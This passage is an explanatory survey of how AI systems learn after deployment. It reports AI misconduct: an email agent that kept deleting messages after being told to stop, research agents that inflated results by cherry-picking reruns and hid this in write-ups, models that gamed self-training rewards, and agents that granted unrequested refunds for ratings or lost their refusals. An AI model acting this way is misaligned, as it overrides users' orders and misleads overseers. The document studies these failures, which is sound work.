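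Her real inbox was much larger. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue's account, reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, the large inbox triggered compaction and "it lost my original instruction". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the summary left out the requirement to get her approval.

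Screenshots show that Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and sent two more orders to stop over the next two minutes, but the agent carried on. Its code included a comment to keep looping "until we clear everything old". According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails before Yue stopped it in person at the computer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

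Compaction explains how the agent lost the first instruction, but not why it ignored later ones that were still recent. Software that condenses 200,000 tokens into 5,000 discards 97.5% of the text, and seven words about approval are easily lost among an inbox full of messages. A rule in a file that the software reloads after every compaction would have survived, though the model could still have failed to follow it. An email account that doesn't let the agent delete anything would protect the messages whatever the agent remembered.

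Learning stored as text can also fail even when nobody deletes the text. Pacchiardi and colleagues list "context rot" as a known problem of learning in context, in which a model becomes less accurate as its context grows. They also warn that saved notes can reinforce themselves, because existing notes influence what the system retrieves later.

### Why new learning can destroy old learning

Notes work well for a fact such as the shop's use of cents. They work less well for a language or a skill, which may be too large to fit in the context and too complicated to write down. A model may have to store that kind of learning in its weights, where the main danger is catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes this as getting worse at old tasks as a result of learning new ones.

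A network with only two weights can show how it happens. Suppose it estimates how many days a parcel will take:

days = w₁ + w₂a

Here a is 0 for a domestic parcel and 1 for a parcel going abroad. Domestic parcels take 2 days and foreign ones take 6. The network first trains only on domestic parcels and ends up with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. It then trains only on foreign parcels. Its first estimate for these is 2 days, which is 4 days too low. Changing either weight has the same effect on that estimate, so training raises each by 2.

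| | w₁ | w₂ | Domestic estimate (correct: 2) | Foreign estimate (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After domestic parcels | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After foreign parcels only | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A solution that fits both | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The network now gets foreign parcels right and domestic ones wrong. It could have stored both facts, but nothing in the second round of training preserved what it had learned about domestic parcels.

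One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the network trains on both kinds of parcel, the only solution without errors is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4. But replay requires storing the old data, which may be private, and training on it repeatedly.

A second remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

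new error + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Domestic estimates depend only on w₁, so F₁ is positive and F₂ is zero. Training can change w₂ for free and again ends at 2 and 4. This method doesn't need the old data, but in a long series of tasks more and more weights become important, and the network has less freedom to learn.

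Engineers can also freeze most weights and train only a few. In the example, they would freeze w₁. In a language model, they often use low-rank adapters, which leave a large matrix W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain 256,000, or 1.6% as many. Freezing W preserves the original weights, but BA can still change the model's answers to old questions. The parcel example avoids this only because w₂ has no effect on domestic parcels.

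### A model that writes its own study notes

A model trained on a new document may still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the material before training on it. They call the method SEAL and each set of rewritten material a self-edit. For the online shop, a self-edit might add that a stored price of 1999 means $19.99 and that a $5 discount means subtracting 500.

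SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage C, writes a self-edit SE, and trains on it, which changes its weights from θ to θ′. The software then removes the passage and tests the updated model with questions about it. In the outer loop, the model learns to write better self-edits. The basic reward is

r = 1 if the update improves the model's answers
r = 0 otherwise

For passages, the researchers used a stricter version in which the model wrote five self-edits per passage and learned to imitate only the one that led to the best answers. They tested each self-edit three times, so one round with 50 passages required 750 training runs and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

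The table shows the percentage of questions that a model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly without seeing the passages, after learning them either one at a time or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
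| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After two rounds of SEAL training, the small model's notes were slightly more useful to it than notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) suggests why rewriting helps. In experiments that added invented facts to the weights of several models, training on a bare statement mainly taught the models to recite it, while training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

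In a second experiment, SEAL also chose the update settings. A model with 1 billion parameters had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, and set the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and the number of passes through the data. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. With settings designed by people, the model solved every puzzle. The test was very small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

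SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn passages one after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. SEAL trains only a small set of weights, called low-rank adapters, but this did not prevent the forgetting. The reward covered only the current passage, and the researchers suggest also penalising drops in accuracy on earlier ones.

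People also decided what the model learned. They supplied each passage with questions and correct answers, told the model to list the passage's implications, and set the learning rate in the passage experiment. Without the questions and answers there would have been no reward. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while it still has access to the passage, but they did not test this.

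### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, describes a way for language models to take in new facts with less forgetting. The method comes from *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which compares today's models to people with a form of amnesia who remember the distant past and the present moment but cannot form new lasting memories. The paper's model alternates between receiving new data and "sleep", when it works only on what it already has.

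The network contains a chain of memory blocks. Fast blocks update often and soon lose what they held, while slow blocks update rarely. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the fast block would overwrite itself ten times before the slow one changed. Before each of these updates, the model goes through a stage called consolidation:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
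2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes all the others.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as a teacher. A second version, with the update and the new weights, acts as the student.
4. The software trains the new weights until the student's output resembles the teacher's, using text that the two versions generate. The student also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's text in a similar way.
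5. The software applies the update and clears any weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

Consolidation combines two of the remedies for forgetting. It changes only new weights, and it replays old knowledge through generated text, so nobody has to store the original data.

The second stage, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model writes practice material and mixes in unrelated knowledge by switching on randomly chosen parts of the network. The software keeps the most promising samples, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for the samples that improved their copies.

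Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test with passages and questions.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

The full method did slightly better than SEAL, but most of the gain came from dreaming, the part that resembles SEAL. The full method scored 80% on the visual puzzles and SEAL scored 72.5%, a difference of three correct answers if the researchers made the same 40 attempts.

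The best evidence for consolidation comes from a test with two languages the models had not encountered in training, Manchu and Kalamang. When an ordinary model learned both in its context, one after the other, it translated much worse than when it learned only one, falling most of the way back to its original level. A model with three consolidation stages nearly matched its single-language scores. Ordinary training on the two languages caused severe forgetting of at least one. The Google system also beat elastic weight consolidation in three other tests, which required models to learn new categories of text over time.

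A sequence of two languages is short compared with years of use. The system also can't grow forever, because the suggested implementation creates all the spare weights at the start and activates them as needed. The model sleeps after a fixed number of steps rather than controlling when it sleeps. Dreaming needs a task with a score, which people provided in these experiments.

### A model that edits its own weights

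In both SEAL and the sleep framework, a training program calculates the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, choose the changes directly. They blocked gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to decide how to adjust each weight.

Before a session, the model answered 256 practice math problems, and software graded the answers. The model could then write programs to inspect and change a copy of its weights. It could also run the network up to 20 times, to compare the original and edited versions on the same problems or to read hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

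In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, while 96% of the completed ones were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it often failed to stop. It compared the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers and first edited a late layer, where they differed most. Tests showed that this made things worse. It then moved to layer 8 and made the change

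W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

where u is the direction that separated unfinished answers from finished ones. The edit removes 5% of whatever the matrix W writes in that direction, so a value of 2.0 becomes 1.9. All three of the model's tests favoured the edit, and it submitted it. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The researchers then added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit the edit. In eight sessions, it withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 points. It added 0.5 to one type of setting in every layer that used that type, and fewer answers ran out of space.

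The gain seems to come less from learning new mathematics than from fixing a bad habit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The sessions didn't build on one another, because each started from the original weights. All the test problems were in mathematics, so they couldn't show whether the edit damaged other abilities.

### Repairing a damaged copy

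In another experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of the math test problems. The undamaged model repaired it, given only the information that some values were corrupt.

The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the typical weight in that matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix in layer 30 and at most 163 in the others. The model limited every weight in that matrix and 19 others to 15 times the typical size. This raised accuracy in mathematics from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55%, so the other 19 changes had lowered accuracy overall.

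The repair also worked on six image benchmarks, although the model had tested it only on text. Average accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score. The diagnosis is impressive, but the fault was unusually easy to see. When the researchers added weaker noise to the same rows, the model worked about as well as before.

Smaller models from the same family did much worse at editing their own weights:

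| Parameters | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit; 90% of its programs failed |
| 4 billion | Added random noise, solved nothing in its tests, and finally withdrew its edits |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27 billion | Improved slightly in one session and by up to 6.6 points in later ones |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The pattern is clear, but each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights. The largest model completed several, and it withdrew its edit in the first, which had the same limit on answer length as the smaller models' sessions.

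In these experiments, people chose mathematics as the subject and supplied the practice problems, the correct answers, the grading software and the safeguard. They instructed the model to study its unfinished answers, look for the cause and compare versions. They also provided a function for weakening a direction in a matrix, which the model used in its layer 8 edit. The model chose what to change, by how much, and whether to keep the result.

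Unlike ordinary training, this method leaves a short program that people can read and reverse. People can see from the program exactly which numbers changed, but they still have to test the model to find out what else the change affected. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new version before anyone uses it.

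## How reliable is what a system teaches itself?

In most of the experiments so far, the right answers came from outside the model. People wrote the answer keys for SEAL, and in Absolute Zero a computer checked the model's answers by running programs. A system that learns alone in an unfamiliar environment often has neither kind of check, so it must judge its own answers. If it accepts a wrong answer, it trains on that error, which then affects how it judges later answers.

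How much this matters depends on the field. Anyone can check a program by running it, a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof, and a game of chess ends in a win, loss or draw. Medicine, history and personal advice rarely allow such checks. A patient may recover despite the treatment, and ten accounts of a battle may all rely on one mistaken chronicle. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out that software that runs code or checks arithmetic stays equally reliable however good the model becomes. A model's assessment of its own work, by contrast, can change whenever its weights change.

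### Five votes

The usual substitute for an answer key is a vote. The model answers the same question several times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, this comes to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68%. If p is 0.4, it is 32%, so voting strengthens false beliefs as well as true ones.

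Training on the votes can compound the effect. The table shows the results if, after each round of training, a single attempt is right as often as the previous vote was.

| Round | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Real training moves less regularly, but *Co-RL* (2026) proves that rewarding agreement with the vote pushes two-choice answers further from 50% in the direction they already lean. Both models in the table would become more consistent, but neither model's votes would show whether it was improving.

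*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the textbook argument for voting, which is that the majority answer becomes almost certain to be right as the number of attempts grows. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. An average score doesn't show whether those assumptions hold for each question. A model that scores 60% on a 100-question test may get the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong on every attempt. Voting would then leave the score at 60%, and training on the majority answers would reinforce the 40 errors.

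If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the vote. For example, if 30% of attempts give the right number and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right number will usually get the most votes. Voting suits mathematics for this reason, and because software can easily tell whether two answers match.

### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned voting into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model gets the questions from a test without the answers. It attempts each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The software then trains the model on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest.

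The table shows the average percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in mathematics.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 |

The gains in mathematics were large and carried over to tests that the model had not practised on. The slight drop in science is consistent with how voting works. GPQA offers four options per question, so the model's starting score of 29% was barely better than guessing, and its votes contained little information. Another model, Qwen3-8B, started at 48% on the same test and gained five points.

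Some of the improvement may come from tidier output. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its accuracy rose by 45 points and its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points. But the method does more than teach the model to always give its old majority answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's original majority answers were right on 66.4% of MATH-500, and that its single answers after training were right more often.

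### How wrong labels can still help

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the model's most common answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and in ten attempts the model answers 15 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 15, so the six other answers correctly get a reward of 0. Only the three 15s and the 12 get the wrong reward.

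This explanation is weaker than it seems, because the four wrong rewards are the ones that push the model toward 15. Wilson and colleagues give a better one. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still increased the estimated chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

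The errors cancel out only if they are unrelated. The update kept its direction when the researchers reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, but not when they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, which cause the same kind of error across many questions. This could also happen in history or medicine, where many wrong answers may come from one outdated source.

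A model that trains on a single problem gets no correction from training on others. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

### Learning to agree with itself

Longer training revealed a more serious problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and majority votes, but trained the model on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems. At each step, the model attempted each of 16 problems 32 times. Early on, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on three separate tests roughly doubled and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached by training on correct answers.

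Accuracy then fell sharply, while agreement between the model's attempts suddenly rose. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a standard final answer that hardly depended on the question. This strategy maximized the reward, because when a model gives the same answer to every question, its attempts always match.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that trained on science questions. One question was about how to prepare a sugar solution, and another was about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer to both was 0. It still earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

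### Why more problems make it worse

He et al. compared five ways for a model to reward itself, one based on votes and four on its confidence. All five raised accuracy at first and later lowered it. Some failed by producing very short answers and others by producing repetitive text. Careful tuning only delayed the collapse, which came at about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings.

The number of training problems made a bigger difference. Over 600 steps, a model trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while one trained on 512 or more collapsed. When the researchers picked 32 problems on which the first vote was nearly always wrong, the model settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other tests.

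*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Some weights affect mainly one problem, and with N problems they get only 1/N of the training signal. Other weights affect every answer, for example by producing a general preference for short answers or for a particular number, and these get a signal from all N problems at once. As N grows, individual answers take longer to settle, so a shared preference has more time to take over. If λ is the strength of the shared preference's influence on each problem, collapse begins at a number of problems roughly proportional to 1/λ², so doubling λ would cause collapse with about a quarter as many problems.

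Ding tested this on a small network. The network never collapsed when Ding removed the shared preference, but it collapsed again when Ding restored the preference. A bonus for varied answers kept the network from giving the same answer to everything, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell.

This may be why test-time training looks safer than it would be for a system that learns continually. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. A deployed system would keep meeting new problems, so its situation would be closer to the DAPO experiment.

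Several methods delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then kept the resulting labels fixed. Training became much more stable and worked about as well, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, and the model kept improving through three passes over the data. *Co-RL* takes the labels from a second agent instead. A partner that leans toward the right answer can correct an agent that leans toward a wrong one, but two agents with the same misconception will reinforce it.

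*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a method designed to detect when right answers are disappearing from the votes and to intervene before the majority settles on a wrong one. The survey cautions that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

### Training on generated text

An older debate about "model collapse" concerns models that learn by copying generated text, without votes or rewards. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data, and their output became less varied and eventually nonsensical.

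Rare facts disappear first because a sample may not include them. If 1% of documents mention a certain disease, and a model writes 100 documents that mention it at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A new model that learns only from those documents could not then learn about the disease.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this happens when each generation's text replaces the earlier data. If developers add the generated text to the original data instead, the disease stays in the training set and much of the damage is avoided. Developers now use generated text widely. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training, calls model collapse "an outdated worry". It says generated examples have largely replaced human-written ones for teaching models to follow instructions, although people still do much of the selection.

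The reply is convincing for a developer who has a clean original dataset and filters what goes into the next one. It is less reassuring for an agent that collects its own data from the web and may be unable to identify which pages a model wrote. Keeping the original data also doesn't correct errors already in it. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far this research applies to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores rather than directly copying text.

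### Inflated results in a research project

A model that carries out a research project has to decide which experiments to run and which results to report, as well as judge individual answers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

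GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and used the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so this can make a useless method look good. For example, if ten identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best will typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

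The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models also described their new mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on.

In this case, the models could measure their performance and had the information they needed to write an accurate report, but they chose the measurements that favoured them. If an agent saved such a report as a note for later sessions, it would start its next project with a false belief about what works.

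It is unclear whether the models meant to mislead anyone, and Owen and Bye also consider confusion and incoherent behaviour as explanations. The test compared two models with one human method, so it can't show how often AI research fails in general. Other evidence points to faster progress, though a model can become better at research without reporting it more honestly. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

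### Checks that help

An outside verifier is the strongest check where one exists. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and how checking it with a tool can overturn it. But a verifier covers only part of most jobs. For example, software can confirm that a drug dose is within the approved range, but that does not show that the patient needs the drug.

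A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Rewarding the model for solutions it judged correct raised its accuracy much more than rewarding it for confidence. Early in training, the model began to exploit its own errors in judging, but it later recovered. One version of the model learned with one wording of the checking instructions and failed with another, so self-checking is a weaker safeguard than a program that does the arithmetic.

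Held-out tests, which the system does not train on, can show when learning has started to do harm. In the DAPO experiment, a labelled sample of 1% of the problems, about 174, was enough to identify a good time to stop, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Fan and colleagues' self-editing model withdrew most of its edits after it was given their results on unseen problems. A held-out test becomes less useful if the system tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, because some of that score will be luck. Testing the chosen version on new problems gives a fairer result.

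Records of where a belief came from help people find errors that don't show in a final score. Epoch's researchers discovered the reruns by reading transcripts. They also found that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had based its method on SDPO, which it had probably memorised in training. Astra's write-up never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched for the name in the code it was given. The hotel robot could keep a simpler record, such as "name given by the guest, not checked", so that staff would know what to correct if the guest was joking. The evidence for records is more limited than the evidence for verifiers and tests. It shows that records help people catch mistakes, but not that a system with good records learns more accurately.

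A system can also learn less, or nothing, from answers it is unsure of. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO in two ways, one of which used no answer key. It kept the problems on which the model's answers agreed most often, and this still greatly delayed the collapse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make smaller updates when another set of attempts might have produced a different majority answer. Their method matched or beat the strongest existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons.

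This kind of caution works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Suppose it learns from a two-choice question only when all five of its attempts agree. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, 88% of the unanimous answers will be correct. If the chance is 40%, only 12% will be correct, and the model will learn mostly errors even though its attempts agree. Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside supervision, a system generally cannot tell when its majority answer is wrong.

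## Can a system's own learning weaken its safety training?

A system can become less safe even if everything it learns is correct. During post-training, developers teach most models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware. Practice at coding can make a model more likely to do whatever someone asks, even though the practice contains nothing about refusing.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this problem misevolution, a harmful change in an agent that arises from its own learning, even without an attacker. They found it in all four parts of an agent that they examined: the model's weights, the memory, the tools (programs that the agent writes or downloads), and the workflow (the steps that turn a request into an answer). The evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

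### Training on harmless exercises

To study the effect of updating weights, the researchers compared models before and after self-training. Four of the models came from Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own programming exercises. The researchers gave each model harmful requests, and a separate AI model judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and the percentage of refusals on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malware.

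| Absolute Zero model | Safe responses, before | Safe responses, after | Malware refusals, before | Malware refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 | 59.5 | not tested | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 | 57.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 | 63.5 | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 | 60.8 | 32.5 | 5.0 |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 malware requests to refusing one. All four models also did worse on two other sets of harmful requests. The researchers then ran the self-training themselves on the two smaller models and tested them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

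SEAgent, which operates desktop software, learned from tasks that an AI tutor made harder as the agent improved. Across 140 risky situations, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% before this training to 55.3% after it. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in situations involving CAPTCHA tests. Before training, SEAgent refused a request to add a horrific picture to an ordinary video to startle viewers, but afterwards it carried out the request.

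The Absolute Zero results show that self-training can erode weak safeguards, but not how much safety a carefully trained model would lose. The general models were "base" models, which had not gone through the post-training that normally teaches refusal, and the coding models refused only about a third of malware requests before self-training. *AgentGen*, a larger system built on the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, also became less safe after training on planning tasks it had generated, so the effect isn't limited to base models.

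### Does ordinary fine-tuning do the same?

Shao and colleagues examined the exercises that Absolute Zero had written and found nothing harmful in them. They then took the exercises that the smaller coding model had solved correctly and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the solutions. This is ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead of rewards.

The copy's share of safe responses fell even further, from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the model trained with Absolute Zero's own method. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research that also found weaker refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. One explanation is that safety training is shallow, so later training for other purposes easily overwrites it.

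Safety training can therefore weaken even when a system doesn't direct its own learning. Self-direction makes this harder to prevent, because no engineer is choosing the data and adding examples of refusals. The comparison between imitation and learning from rewards covers only one model, and it doesn't show that imitation is always worse. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), groups of agents learned only from one another, and their resistance to harmful requests and their truthfulness both fell. The paper found a steady decline under reward-based training too.

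### Notes that make an agent less cautious

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its success rate on those problems rose from 46% to 60%.

The researchers then sent it the 160 malware requests. Without its notes, the model refused 99.4% of them, so it had started with strong safety training. With the notes in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6% of requests. The agent didn't refuse the remaining quarter, but the judge didn't count those results as successful attacks.

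The notes may not account for the whole drop. In the first test, the model was told only that it was a helpful coding assistant. In the second, it was also told to learn from previous successes and use the saved strategies. The extra instructions, or the longer context, could have affected its answers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the length of the added text could explain such results. They gave seven models notes from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes, then tested the models on harmful tasks. When the notes stayed fixed during the test, every model became less safe on all three benchmarks. They also ran agents that kept adding notes as they worked, and compared them with agents that had no notes but whose general instructions were lengthened by the same amount. The table shows the percentage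 of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase. A note about a completed task describes how to do something, but rarely when not to. For example, a note on lighting something in a kitchen is useful, but it could also help a household robot carry out a request to start a fire. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more notes at once, even though each note was harmless.

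Some of the increase came from greater competence. The notes sometimes fixed the format of the agent's output, which allowed it to complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This was the main cause of 39% of the newly unsafe cases for Claude in the household test, but only 9% in the browser test.

Notes can also make an agent more cautious. When agents were given both harmful and harmless tasks, saving examples of refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current memory systems force a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

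### Refunds for everyone

An agent that learns from ratings may find a shortcut that earns good ratings without helping anyone. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received a new request and records of three successful and three failed interactions. In one customer service case, a customer asked about the exchange policy. The records showed that refunds had led to high satisfaction scores, so the agent gave a refund that the customer hadn't requested.

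The researchers tested seven leading models of the time. The table shows how many responses the AI judge labeled unsafe in one of three runs.

| Field | All seven models (of 70) | GPT-5 (of 10) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer service | 63 | 8 | 10 |
| Medicine | 50 | 6 | 10 |
| Finance | 22 | 0 | 9 |

Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe response. Human judges disagreed with the AI judge on at most two of the 40 cases for any model. The paper's text cites GPT-5 as a model that chose such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases, but in this run GPT-5 chose them in 14 of 40, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them in 39 of 40.

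The models seemed more careful when the danger was obvious. When a user who had been shot in the chest asked whether to go to hospital, Claude Sonnet 4 told them to call emergency services and explained that the low satisfaction scores for such advice did not matter in a real emergency. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

The researchers wrote these records to make a bad action look successful. In the service cases, the instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test shows that a misleading record can override a model's judgment, but it does not measure how often agents would accumulate such records in real work.

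A simulation with 100 customer conversations comes closer to answering that. Another copy of the agent's model played the customers, and the agent saved the ratings as it went. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. But the ratings may have been less realistic than the conversations, because the evaluator instructions printed in the paper allow high scores only for a representative who lies about a product.

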